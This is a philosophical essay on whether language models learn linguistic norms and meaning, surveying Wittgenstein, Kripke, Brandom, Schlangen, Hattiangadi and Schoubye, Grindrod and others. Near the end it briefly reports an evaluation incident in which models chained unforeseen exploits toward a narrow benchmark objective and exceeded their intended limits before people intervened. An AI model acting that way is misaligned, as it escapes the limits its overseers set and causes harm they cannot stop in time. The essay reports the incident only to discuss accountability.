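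Someone who misunderstands an order could also misunderstand an interpretation of it. If any action can accord with a rule on some interpretation, it can also conflict with the rule on another, and it then makes no sense to speak of obeying the rule. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it. Someone can go by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts. Following a rule is therefore a practice, and a person who thinks he is following one may be wrong.

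Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein thought that rules determine what words mean. In the early 1930s he wrote that without its rules the word "not" has no meaning yet. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that he later gave this up and saw only an analogy between meaning and rules. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, defends the older reading, on which rules do determine meaning. He thinks this is compatible with explaining meaning by use, since chess has its rules only because people play it that way, and the same is true of "not". He also thinks people can follow a rule without being able to state it. He once read the phrase "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but only later worked out that "cometh" is singular.

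### Kripke's plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these passages into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that, given what she meant by "plus" in the past, she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

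- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions, so her past answers don't show which one she meant. She may reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something that gives a different result from counting in the new case.

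A natural reply is that she meant plus because she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke has two main objections. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, and her dispositions determine what she means, then her wrong answers are correct answers for some other function. Kripke concludes that what she meant must settle what she ought to answer, and that facts about what she will answer cannot settle this.

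The same problem arises for "some". Nobody has discussed a school with a trillion pupils, so all past uses fit a rule on which "some" means "at least one" in smaller schools and "none" in a school that size. This resembles Lewis's bent grammar with its forty cabbages. Lewis was content to say that the straight rule is the one to extrapolate, but Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the speakers makes it the rule they meant.

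Kripke himself gives up the search for a fact that makes someone mean plus rather than quus. On his account, people say that a speaker means plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying so if she keeps giving bizarre answers. This describes how a community treats its members, but it does not rule out that the whole community means quus, because the community has also done only finitely many sums. Adding norms therefore doesn't remove the sceptical problem by itself, since corrections and reprimands are also finite and fit more than one rule.

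### Sellars and Brandom

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tried to explain in more detail how norms could give words their meanings. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars describes three kinds of move a speaker must master. A speaker responds to the world with words, as when she sees a ripe tomato and says "This is red". She infers one sentence from another, such as "This is coloured" from "This is red". And she acts on what she has said, as when she says "I'll pick it up now" and does so. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at tomatoes, but it does not infer anything from its squawk.

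If rules govern these moves and a child had to understand the rules before learning to speak, it would already need a language, because rules are usually sentences. Sellars later answered this problem by separating what ought to be the case from what somebody ought to do. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, but the duty to make sure it does belongs to whoever looks after it. Similarly, a child ought to say "red" and not "blue" when it looks at a tomato, but at first only the parents know this and act on it. They correct the child until its speech fits the pattern. The child comes to understand the pattern as a rule later, when it starts to correct others. So on Sellars's account, others can bring a learner's speech into line with a norm before the learner has any idea of it.

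Brandom developed this approach in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Fenoglio summarises its central idea in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) as meaning through participation in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". Asserting something creates a commitment, roughly as signing a contract does. The speaker must defend the claim if challenged and accept what follows from it. If she has good grounds, she is also entitled to the commitment, and her hearers may repeat the claim on her authority. Each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

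Suppose a teacher says "All of the students passed", and Maria is one of the students. A scorekeeper counts the teacher as committed to "Maria passed" and to "Some of the students passed". If a colleague shows her Maria's failed exam paper, the teacher loses her entitlement to the original claim unless she can explain the paper away.

Brandom uses these ideas to explain entailment without starting from truth. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. One claim entails a second if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. For example, anything incompatible with "Some of the students passed", such as "None of the students passed", is also incompatible with "All of the students passed", assuming that there were students. So "all" entails "some". But "some" doesn't entail "all", because "One student failed"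 is incompatible with "all" but compatible with "some".

Brandom reverses the order of explanation in Lewis, who starts with truth conditions. He starts with the commitments speakers hold one another to and derives the relations between sentences from them.

His account still allows for the distinction between literal and implied meaning. A teacher who says "Some of the students passed; indeed, all of them did" does not withdraw a commitment she made in the first half of the sentence, because the two halves are compatible. A scorekeeper therefore has no reason to count "not all" as part of what she literally claimed, even if most hearers would have inferred it. So someone can believe that norms constitute meaning without believing that every norm of conversation does.

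The demand for adequate evidence is an important exception. Grice treats it as a norm for using sentences that already have a meaning. For Brandom, having to answer for one's grounds is part of what makes an utterance an assertion, and he explains the content of sentences by what happens when people assert them. He gives no such role to brevity, orderliness or saying as much as the hearer needs.

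### Horwich on use without norms

Paul Horwich also thinks that use constitutes meaning, but he explains use as a regularity. In *Meaning* (1998), he proposes that each word has a basic regularity which, together with people's other beliefs, aims and circumstances, accounts for the rest of its use. For "and", this is roughly the tendency to accept "p and q" when one accepts both p and q, and the reverse. For "red", it is roughly the tendency to accept "That is red" when looking at something clearly red.

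Horwich can therefore allow for mistakes. Someone who calls a blue sock black because of fatigue and bad light still has the usual tendency in using "black". Horwich also accepts that people ought to apply "tiger" only to tigers, but he traces this to the value of having true beliefs. A fact can affect what people ought to do without being about norms. For example, it is a chemical fact that a mushroom is poisonous, and that fact is a good reason not to eat it.

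Kripke's sceptic can reply that having a certain disposition does not settle which principle connects dispositions with meanings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) points out. One principle uses the woman's dispositions to assign addition to "plus", and another uses the same dispositions to assign quaddition. Horwich needs a reason to prefer the ordinary principle, but so does someone who says that norms determine meaning, as the community's finite record of corrections showed.

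Lewis's conventions are also arguably free of norms in the relevant sense. The encyclopedia entry notes that they do not seem to require anyone to prescribe anything.

### Whether correctness implies an obligation

Paul Boghossian gave the best-known direct argument that meaning is normative. In terms of "tiger", it goes from a claim about correctness to a claim about what people ought to do:

- If "tiger" means tiger, then it is correct to apply "tiger" to a thing if and only if it is a tiger.
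- So if "tiger" means tiger, a speaker ought to apply "tiger" to a thing if and only if it is a tiger.

Almost everyone accepts the claim about correctness. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that the claim about obligation demands the impossible, because nobody can apply the word to every tiger. Daniel Whiting suggested weakening the claim, so that a speaker ought to apply "tiger" to a thing only if it is a tiger. But as Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist pointed out, this means only that a speaker has no duty to call a goat a tiger, and it does not forbid her to do so. Whiting's later version avoids both problems by replacing "ought to" with "may".

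Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss also argue, against every version of the view, that "correct" has a descriptive sense as well as a normative one. The meaning of "tiger" determines which applications of the word are true, but it does not follow that anyone ought to produce the true ones, just as litmus paper's ability to distinguish acids from alkalis does not imply that anyone ought to pour acid.

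Whiting thinks that someone who falsely shouts "tiger" to clear a campsite breaks a semantic obligation, although something more important may outweigh it, as an emergency can outweigh a promise. Hattiangadi replies that there is no obligation if neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether she tells the truth, whereas real obligations remain even when nobody feels like meeting them. Whiting answers that the speaker still commits a small violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudine Verheggen finds this unconvincing, because such a speaker chooses her word precisely for what it means. It is hard to see what the speaker at the campsite has done wrong as a user of English.

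Facts about meaning help produce some obligations. Someone who wants campers to know about a tiger ought to say "tiger", not "teapot". But someone who wants to stay dry ought to take an umbrella when it rains, and that doesn't make rain normative. Verheggen argues that meanings, unlike the weather, always create some obligation for a person who intends to say something, whatever else she wants. The encyclopedia replies that she may want only to say something meaningful, without caring whether it is correct.

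Another proposal separates misusing a word from saying something false. A man who mistakes a large striped dog for a tiger at dusk and shouts "tiger" has said something false, but he has used the word according to its meaning. On this view, a man who thinks "arcane" means ancient misuses the word when he calls a Roman coin arcane. Several philosophers think that speakers ought to avoid such misuse. Their opponents answer that if he regularly uses "arcane" this way, it means ancient when he says it. He may be hard to understand, but that gives him a reason to change only if he wants others to understand him.

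The direct argument from correctness to obligation therefore seems to fail, but norms may still have something to do with meaning. *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism* (Verheggen 2011) distinguishes the trivial claim that words have conditions of correct application from two stronger claims, that norms determine those conditions and that statements about them have normative implications. Boghossian's argument concerns the implications, whereas Brandom holds that norms determine the conditions. Brandom's view could be true even if nobody ever had a duty to say "tiger".

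That view faces separate objections. People can usually state the conventions they follow, at least roughly, but they are very bad at stating the rules for ordinary words. Child's experience with "cometh" suggests that this objection is not decisive, because he recognised the error before he could state the rule. Another objection is that if following a rule requires an intention to follow it, speakers must have thoughts with content before their words mean anything, and defenders of the view must explain where that content comes from. Kaluziński (2023), in *Rules, practices, and assessment of linguistic behaviour*, reports the criticism that even rules that determine meaning are not genuinely normative, since they bind only people who have agreed to take part in the practice.

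According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Allan Gibbard takes the intermediate position that the concept of meaning is normative but the property is not. If he is right, someone who says that a word means tiger takes a stand on how to use it, although the facts about the word are not normative. *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, the main entry, which Glüer and Wikforss helped to write, says that philosophers have reached little consensus.

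### The argument for inseparability

These views suggest a simple argument that a language model cannot learn meaning without norms:

1. Use constitutes the meaning of words.
2. Norms govern the use of words.
3. Therefore, a model that learns the meaning of words from their use also learns the norms.

The word "use" can change its meaning during this argument. *Wittgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence* (Molino and Tagliabue, 2023) traces a line from Wittgenstein to modern language models. Margaret Masterman attended his 1933–34 course and later founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which worked on machine translation. Around the same time, linguists proposed that two expressions are similar in meaning to the extent that they occur in similar linguistic contexts. This idea is behind word2vec, a 2013 program that learned to represent words by predicting a missing word from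 its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word.

For a language model trained on text, the use of a word consists of the other words around it. Molino and Tagliabue warn that this is not what Wittgenstein meant by "use", because even his builders' language mixes words with actions. A transcript of a day on the building site might read "slab, slab, pillar, slab, beam". Because people build walls in a regular order, a model could learn to predict the next call without anything to connect "slab" with slabs. Ordinary text is far richer, since people also write about slabs, builders and what builders do when someone calls, but it still records only part of use. If the whole of use constitutes meaning, a model trained on text has not yet had access to everything that constitutes it.

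Even within text, not every pattern in how people use a word can be part of its meaning. People write "please" more often to some readers than to others, and they tend to write "some" when "all" is false, but neither pattern is part of what the word literally means. Horwich and Brandom can both exclude such patterns, because on each account only part of use constitutes meaning. Horwich looks for the basic regularity that explains the others, and Brandom asks what a speaker is committed to by using the word.

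### Which norms meaning depends on

All three kinds of norm govern use, and this is where the argument becomes misleading. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) defines a symbol as "the rendering of a social norm", where the norm is the custom of connecting a certain word or gesture with a certain meaning. In everyday English, however, "social norm" also covers queueing and not reading other people's letters. A reader who accepts that words depend on social norms may therefore suppose that a machine that has learned the words must also have learned some norms of polite behaviour.

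We can test whether a word's meaning depends on a particular norm by imagining a community that gives up that norm completely and asking what would happen to the word's meaning.

| What everyone gives up | What happens to "tiger" |
|---|---|
| Any standard for which animals to call "tiger" | It no longer means tiger, and may mean nothing |
| Truthfulness | People stop relying on the word, and its meaning eventually lapses or changes |
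| Relevance, brevity and giving enough information | It still means tiger, although conversation becomes exhausting |
| Kindness and respect for property | It still means tiger |

The semantic norm is the only one whose loss is immediately a loss of meaning. Truthfulness is a conversational norm, but it has a special position, as it does for both Lewis and Brandom. A community can tolerate many lies about tigers, but if nobody's use of "tiger" had any connection with what they believed about tigers, nothing in the community's present behaviour would make the word mean tigers. The remaining conversational norms affect what people convey with the word, and moral norms affect whether they use it to frighten others.

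This thought experiment does not show that the semantic standard is a norm in the strong sense that Hattiangadi rejects. Horwich would say that the first community had lost a regularity, and he would predict the same result.

The encyclopedia entry identifies a similar confusion in arguments that meaning is normative because people ought to tell the truth. Timothy Williamson proposed that one must assert only what one knows. If he is right, this rule applies equally to assertions about tigers and teapots, and it could be essential to asserting without being part of what any word means. Brandom would dispute this because he explains meaning through assertion. The case for including even one conversational norm in meaning therefore depends on accepting that meaning should be explained that way.

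### Learning something that depends on norms

Even if norms constitute meaning, it does not follow that learning meanings requires learning the norms. Hydrogen and oxygen constitute water, but children learn to recognise water without learning any chemistry. The value of a banknote depends on laws and on expectations among strangers, but a seven-year-old may know what it will buy without having heard of a central bank.

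Whether speakers must grasp the norms for their words depends on how those norms come to apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possibilities. The laws of a state apply to citizens who have never accepted them or even heard of them. The rules of ice hockey apply to players who have accepted them, even when a player breaks them by deliberately spearing an opponent. On the most traditional view of language, speakers give words their meanings by following rules that guide each use. If semantic norms are like laws, a learner's words could have meanings that depend on norms she knows nothing about, but if the norms must guide speakers, she needs at least a practical grasp of them to speak meaningfully.

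"Learning the norms" is also ambiguous. It may mean learning which uses are correct under a norm, learning that people treat the norm as a standard and criticise those who break it, or accepting the standard oneself. Child cites Wittgenstein's contrast between a statute book and a work of anthropology about how a nation deals with its thieves. The two books could contain much the same information about penalties for theft, but a judge uses the statute book to decide what to do with the thief. An anthropologist could learn everything in both without ever sentencing anyone. The numbered argument does not settle whether a model could ever be in the judge's position.

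Still, knowing what a word means comes very close to knowing which of its uses are correct under semantic norms. According to the encyclopedia entry, the normative and descriptive notions of correctness divide a word's uses in the same way. A learner who knows that "tiger" is true of tigers and nothing else therefore already knows which applications would be correct under a semantic norm.

The water example also has a limit, because some words are about norms. Someone who doesn't know that people hold one another to their promises doesn't know what "promise" means. Something similar is true of "lie", "rude", "owe" and "steal". To learn what these words mean, a model would have to learn a good deal about conversational and moral norms, at least as an anthropologist knows them. But it would need to know about those norms only because these particular words are about them, and it wouldn't need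 that knowledge to learn "tiger" or "some".

### Which version survives

The strong version of the claim holds when restricted to semantic norms, because a model that has learned what a word means has learned what counts as applying it correctly. Philosophers who deny that meaning is normative can accept this, although they would call what the model has learned a set of truth conditions or a regularity. The restricted claim is easy to defend because it does not imply that the model regards this standard of correctness as binding, or that it will use the word to say true things.

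For conversational norms, a weaker claim about evidence survives: learning literal meaning from text may well require learning a good deal about truthfulness and informativeness. A model that works out what sentences mean from what people write must allow for how people choose what to write. If writers were no more likely to write "There is a tiger in the garden" when there was one than when there wasn't, their text would be a poor guide to when the sentence is true. A model must also allow for informativeness to avoid treating "not all" as part of the literal meaning of "some". This would be knowledge of how writers behave, like the codebreaker's knowledge of her enemies. How much of it a learner needs depends on what the text contains, and the claim that norms constitute meaning does not settle how much that is.

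The argument does not extend to moral norms, except for words that are about them. Someone who tells an assistant to "delete the old files" has some reason to trust that it understands "old" and "file", and perhaps that it knows how much people leave out of their requests. But none of the three numbered steps gives the user a reason to expect that it will leave the colleague's folder alone.

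## The view that models match the norms without taking part in them

Several philosophers and computer scientists think that a language model does not take part in the norms of language, much as an anthropologist who studies a nation's penalties for theft does not sentence anyone. Its output can fit the norms very well because the model has learned the regularities they leave in text. But on this view, the model lacks the standing of a speaker, who owes others reasons for what she says and can ask them for theirs.

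Most defenders of the view build on Brandom's account of assertion as a commitment that the speaker must defend. Other philosophers go further and deny that a model understands any words, or that its sentences mean anything.

### Schlangen's tiger

Schlangen's *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) begins with a test that he admits is unfair. He asked GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to describe the colour green, and it answered that green is "refreshing and vibrant". When the user then holds two objects up to the screen and asks which is green, the model repeats its description. Many researchers have concluded that models need images or video as well as text. Assistants that accept photographs can now answer the question, but Schlangen thinks that more kinds of data would still leave something out.

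Suppose a woman looks past her friend's shoulder and says "There is a tiger". The obvious explanation is that there is one. If the animal is actually Tibby, an oversized tabby cat, the explanation has to include the woman's belief, since she spoke because she took Tibby for a tiger. Her friend reasons in the opposite direction, from her words to her belief and from her belief to the animal. To do this, he must know how such words are connected with such beliefs, and how such beliefs are connected with tigers.

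A program that writes captions for pictures has learned a simpler connection, roughly "given an image with these features, output 'there is a tiger'". If its captions usually agree with the ones people wrote, its behaviour conforms to a norm. For a human speaker, Schlangen thinks, each link contains an "ought":

- Someone who sees an animal with these features ought to believe that there is a tiger.
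- Someone who believes that there is a tiger ought to believe that there is a mammal, and a four-legged animal.
- Someone who believes that there is a tiger, and wants to tell somebody so in English, ought to say "There is a tiger".

The friend can dispute an "ought" by saying that its conditions do not hold, because the animal is a cat, or by rejecting the norm itself and asking "Says who?" Norm conformance is behaviour that matches a norm, whatever produces it, whereas norm participation is treating the norm as a reason that people can give, ask for and dispute. The captioning program conforms but does not participate, because a user who thinks the animal is a leopard cannot argue with it.

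On Schlangen's account, these norms also explain why people correct one another even when they have understood. If the woman pronounces "tiger" as a German word, her friend knows what she means but may still tell her how to say it. If she calls a leopard a tiger, he may point out that leopards have spots. But "That's not a tiger, it's a refrigerator" hardly works as a correction, because it would require an implausibly large change in what she believes.

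The norm for saying "There is a tiger" applies only to someone who wants to inform another person, so it avoids the objections to Boghossian's argument. But like the advice to take an umbrella, it may not be a norm in the strong sense. Schlangen needs only the weaker claim that speakers treat the norm as a reason.

### Repair and correction

Researchers who study conversation use "repair" for the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Schlangen uses their findings to show that participation is a regular part of talk. Golinkoff (1986) found that about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to repair. Schlangen interprets these exchanges as a child trying out a norm and an adult showing how to follow it. Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) compared conversations in several languages and found an attempt at repair about once every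 1.4 minutes. In two studies of dialogue, between 4 and 5.8 per cent of turns contained a request for clarification.

People also create temporary norms. Two friends moving furniture may call one odd stool "the mushroom", and each then expects the other to keep using the name. Psychologists call this a conceptual pact. Disputes about words occasionally reach court. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists classify them as fruit.

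The figures show that repair is common, but not that every repair is about a norm. Someone who asks "Which files?" may lack information, and someone who says "Sorry?" may not have heard. Disputes about how people ought to use a word, such as the one about tomatoes, are better evidence for Schlangen's claim, but he acknowledges that they are rarer. The frequency of repair also doesn't show that words would lose their meaning without it. Someone who reads English well but has never spoken to anyone in it would have no experience of repair in English, yet would still understand the word "tiger".

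One could object that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correction, so nobody could tell whether it was taking part in the norms or only matching them. Schlangen replies that this assumes the data contain a single set of correct norms for researchers to find. For many words no such set exists. Gardeners disagree about which plants are weeds, and a system that has learned the most common answer still cannot defend it to a gardener who doesn't consider dandelions weeds.

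### What a model can pick up from text

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the stronger claim that a system with access only to text cannot learn meaning. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, retells their best-known thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and communicate by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus listens in and learns the patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. When a bear attacks A, she grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail at this point, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

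Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson replied that most people would be no help against a bear either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who have become experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them long enough could advise A well without ever having touched a stick. The octopus in the original story lacked exposure to a certain topic of conversation, which more text would supply.

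Bender and Koller predict that A would find the octopus out, and they also claim that it does not understand. The prediction fails once the extra islanders are added, but Bender and Koller can still say that the well-informed octopus has no idea what a stick is. Gubelmann answers that they wrongly suppose a word has meaning because it corresponds to things in the world. If the norms of a community give words their meaning, as Brandom holds, there is no further step of attaching "stick" to sticks for the octopus to miss.

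Gubelmann concludes from this theory that there is no principled limit to what a model can do with language. He reasons that people who follow norms leave recognisable patterns in what they write, and that a model can represent these patterns and infer from them the norms for using a word. He thinks the success of models since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 supports this conclusion and counts against Bender and Koller.

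The success of language models is weaker evidence about meaning than about performance. A philosopher who explains meaning as correspondence between words and things can give up the prediction that these models would fail and still keep the theory, by arguing that people describe the world in such detail that a system can answer well without connecting any word to any thing. Whether the patterns in text are enough to identify the norms is also partly a mathematical question, and the absence of a principled limit does not guarantee that they are.

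Gubelmann's paper leaves open whether models understand what they write, but in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a talk from the same year, Gubelmann (2024) says that on Brandom's view they don't. On that view, a model acts in accordance with rules without following them, and it cannot decide to break one, for example by lying. According to the paper, being able to break a rule matters because a norm prescribes what to do, so someone follows it only if she can decide not to.

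An assistant will produce falsehoods when a user asks it to play a liar in a story, so it can at least outwardly depart from the norm of truthfulness. Gubelmann could reply that it is then conforming to another pattern, the way liars talk in stories. To settle the matter, he would need a test of whether a system makes decisions that does not already assume that only rule-followers make them, and he does not describe one.

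Ye and Moore are more generous to the models, claiming that they already grasp social and moral constructions as concepts. If this is true of promising, a model would know more than which words tend to occur near "promise". It would know, for instance, that a woman who promised to return a book ought to return it even if she would now rather keep it. This would answer the charge that a model has learned only patterns among words. But someone can have a concept of a practice without taking part in it, so this would not settle whether a model can itself make a promise.

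### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's sentences have even a literal meaning. Anandi Hattiangadi is one of the philosophers who reject the step from correctness to obligation, and this argument does not depend on that step. It has two premises:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
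2. Language models cannot have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an imagined case. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket or baseball bat. Everybody else can see this, and they naturally suppose that she means the sports equipment. If her words had that meaning, she would have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They have not surveyed anyone, but the judgement is plausible. It also fits Grice's remark that a hearer must know which sense of "vice" a speaker intended to know what the speaker said.

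Intentions matter for many other words. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true when the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, but false when she is comparing him with people in general. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but not in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from such examples to all words. Like Lewis, they hold that the same marks could belong to endlessly many languages. On their view, a speaker's intentions and beliefs connect her words with the conventions of one language. She need not be able to state those intentions and beliefs. It is enough that her thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

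The second premise rests on how models work. A model receives numbers that stand for tokens, and engineers have used the same type of system to process images, brain scans and proteins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that nothing in the model records that its numbers represent words. They also point out that the model converts "bat" into the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about caves or cricket. The model also chooses each token partly at random, so it may give incompatible answers to the same question. Sita may choose among several sentences too, but they all express what she believes.

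The point about "bat" is true only of the first stage of processing. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, a transformer, the design behind current language models, then repeatedly replaces the vector for each word with a new one that depends on the surrounding words. A model can therefore represent "bat" differently in a text about caves than in one about cricket.

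Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue more generally that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. But Kripke's sceptic would say the same of the activity in Sita's brain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye credit her with concepts that already have content, and they need to explain where that content comes from before anyone can conclude that a model has nothing similar.

### Borrowed meanings

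Other philosophers accept that a model may lack Sita's intentions but argue that it can still use words with the meanings people have given them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who learns the name of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable web page. The page credits him with one of Gödel's proofs. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him and could not pick him out. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who use it for him, and a model also gets its words from people.

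Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Borrowing a name therefore requires at least a slight intention to use it as others do.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copier reproduces what Carson wrote, while a model composes new text. They add that training would have produced the same model if English words had had different meanings but had occurred in the same patterns. This second objection is weaker than the first and proves little, because the copier would also have worked in the same way, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that its copies have meaning.

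Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider the proposal that words such as "and" and "some" get their meaning from their role in reasoning, which a model could learn from text alone. But an AND-gate, a simple electronic circuit, follows the same pattern as "and", with high and low voltages in place of true and false sentences. They conclude that the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if it connects things that already express propositions.

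Grindrod offers a more promising defence. Philosophers have separate theories of how thoughts and words come to be about things, and writers on language models have mostly asked whether a model's internal states satisfy a theory about thoughts. Grindrod agrees that they probably do not, but denies that this makes the model's words meaningless. He argues that words depend on a language that already exists, so a person who says "tiger" does not have to connect the word with tigers afresh. Grindrod applies theories of language by Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan and concludes that models do use words meaningfully. On Evans's theory, however, models cannot act as producers in a naming practice. The producers for the name "Peano" are roughly the people whose acquaintance with Peano keeps the name attached to him.

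If a sentence's literal meaning comes from its words and their arrangement in English, we still need to know what makes a string of marks an English sentence. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand has not written English. A model that has learned from English text and gives relevant answers to English questions has a far better claim to have written English. Grindrod's conclusion is therefore more plausible than the claim that the outputs are meaningless, although it covers less than it may seem to, because Grindrod deliberately sets aside whether models perform speech acts or convey implicatures. A model's words could have literal meaning even if the model never asserted anything.

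This dispute matters less in practice than the title of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper suggests. They accept that readers give a model's output an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it. For example, someone who asks a model whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, will take "bat" to mean the animal and may learn something true.

### Functions acquired in training

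Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that some models do meet the standards for thoughts. Grindrod reports that a state inside the system must be causally connected to the thing it represents, and that the system must have acquired a function that involves the world. For example, evolution gave the frog's eyes, brain and tongue the function of catching flies, so when a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say that it has mistaken the dirt for a fly.

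The causal connection is easy to find. A model is connected with Birmingham through what people have written about the city, much as we are connected with Aristotle through old texts. The function is harder to find, because predicting the next token seems to concern only relations among words. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the function mainly in post-training. If people rate answers for truth and developers use the ratings to adjust the model, the model may acquire the function of saying what is true. They also suggest that examples in a user's prompt might set a standard of correctness, and that a model may learn the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of play.

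Grindrod objects that post-training is a relatively small addition. A base model such as GPT-3 already produced impressive text, and it would be odd if a small adjustment turned meaningless text into meaningful text. This objection weakens as developers do more post-training, especially when they reward a model for succeeding at tasks whose outcome does not depend only on words. Gubelmann has a different objection. He sees no reason to treat a model's vectors as symbols that need a connection with the world, although he accepts that future research could provide such a reason.

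If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's states can be correct or incorrect, as the frog's can. That would not make the model a participant in Schlangen's sense, since the frog can be mistaken about flies without owing anyone an explanation.

### Standing as a social position

In his paper on asymmetric communication from July 2026, Fenoglio treats participation as a position that someone occupies among other people. He claims that exchanges between people and language models have three features, however capable the model is:

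- Only the people enforce standards of correctness.
- Only the people are accountable for what follows.
- The model's output has standing in the conversation only if a person takes it up.

On this view, a model's reply has no standing if nobody reads it, and it counts only as a rejected move if a reader rejects it. But needing someone to take up the output does not clearly distinguish models from people, since an unread letter has no effect on anyone either. The difference has to be accountability, because the person who wrote the letter is committed to what it says even if nobody reads it.

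Fenoglio uses these conditions to redescribe familiar faults. He thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's inventing a fact, because the model never undertook to say anything true. Its readers expected evidence from a text that came with no such guarantee. He also thinks that training on human ratings makes a model produce the answers people prefer without giving it their reasons, because there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to be. This last claim goes beyond his theory. If standing depends on a social position and not on any fact about an isolated system, then nothing about what is inside the system follows from the theory. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model represents the reasons for people's preferences.

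He also discusses agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. His example is a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. Models in an evaluation chained together unforeseen exploits to pursue a narrow benchmark objective, and exceeded their intended limits before anyone intervened. Fenoglio agrees that people can lose control of such a system while it is running, because it works faster than they can follow. But he holds that they remain accountable, since they set its objective, permissions and limits. Similarly, if an agent deletes a colleague's folder overnight, the loss is real even though nobody has read the agent's messages, and the people who deployed the agent are responsible for it.

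### Whether the assistants of 2026 take part

Schlangen thought the systems of 2022 were capable only of norm conformance. He wrote that a system would come closer to using language meaningfully if it maintained a coherent set of norms, used them to explain what it does, and responded to correction. Assistants in 2026 explain their answers, accept corrections and object to some instructions.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to "delete the old files", and it leaves a five-year-old tax return. When she asks why, it says that people often need tax records for several years. She replies that by "old" she meant anything from before January. The assistant applies this definition to the rest of her files, but asks whether she has permission to delete a colleague's folder. It has offered a reason, adopted a temporary norm for "old" and questioned an instruction. Outwardly, this is what Schlangen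 asks for, at least within one conversation.

A defender of the view could first object that the assistant's remark about tax records may have nothing to do with why it spared the file. Fenoglio cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked whether they influenced its reports about itself. Lindsey found a limited and highly unreliable ability to report such states. Other researchers found that models could, when asked, describe a tendency they had acquired in further training. These studies concern models' reports about their own states, not disputes about norms, so they are only indirect evidence about the tax return. People also misjudge their own motives, so requiring perfect insight would exclude many human speakers as well.

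A second doubt is about coherence. An assistant that drops a sound definition of "old" as soon as the user complains does not treat the definition as having any authority. Neither does one that agrees to the user's definition and then ignores it ten files later. How much authority an assistant gives a definition is a matter of degree, and experimenters can test it by raising good and bad objections and comparing how often the assistant gives way to each.

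A less convincing argument is that an assistant objects only because its developers trained it to. On Sellars's account, a child also first learns to speak correctly through its parents' training, so the source of an ability does not show whether using it counts as taking part in the norms.

Fenoglio holds that none of these abilities could be enough. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must take part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction her, and must bear the consequences when they stop accepting her word. He acknowledges that no behaviour could meet this criterion. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, but denies that a system could reach it by becoming more capable. An assistant that apologises for deleting the wrong folder loses nothing, though the company that supplied it may lose a customer.

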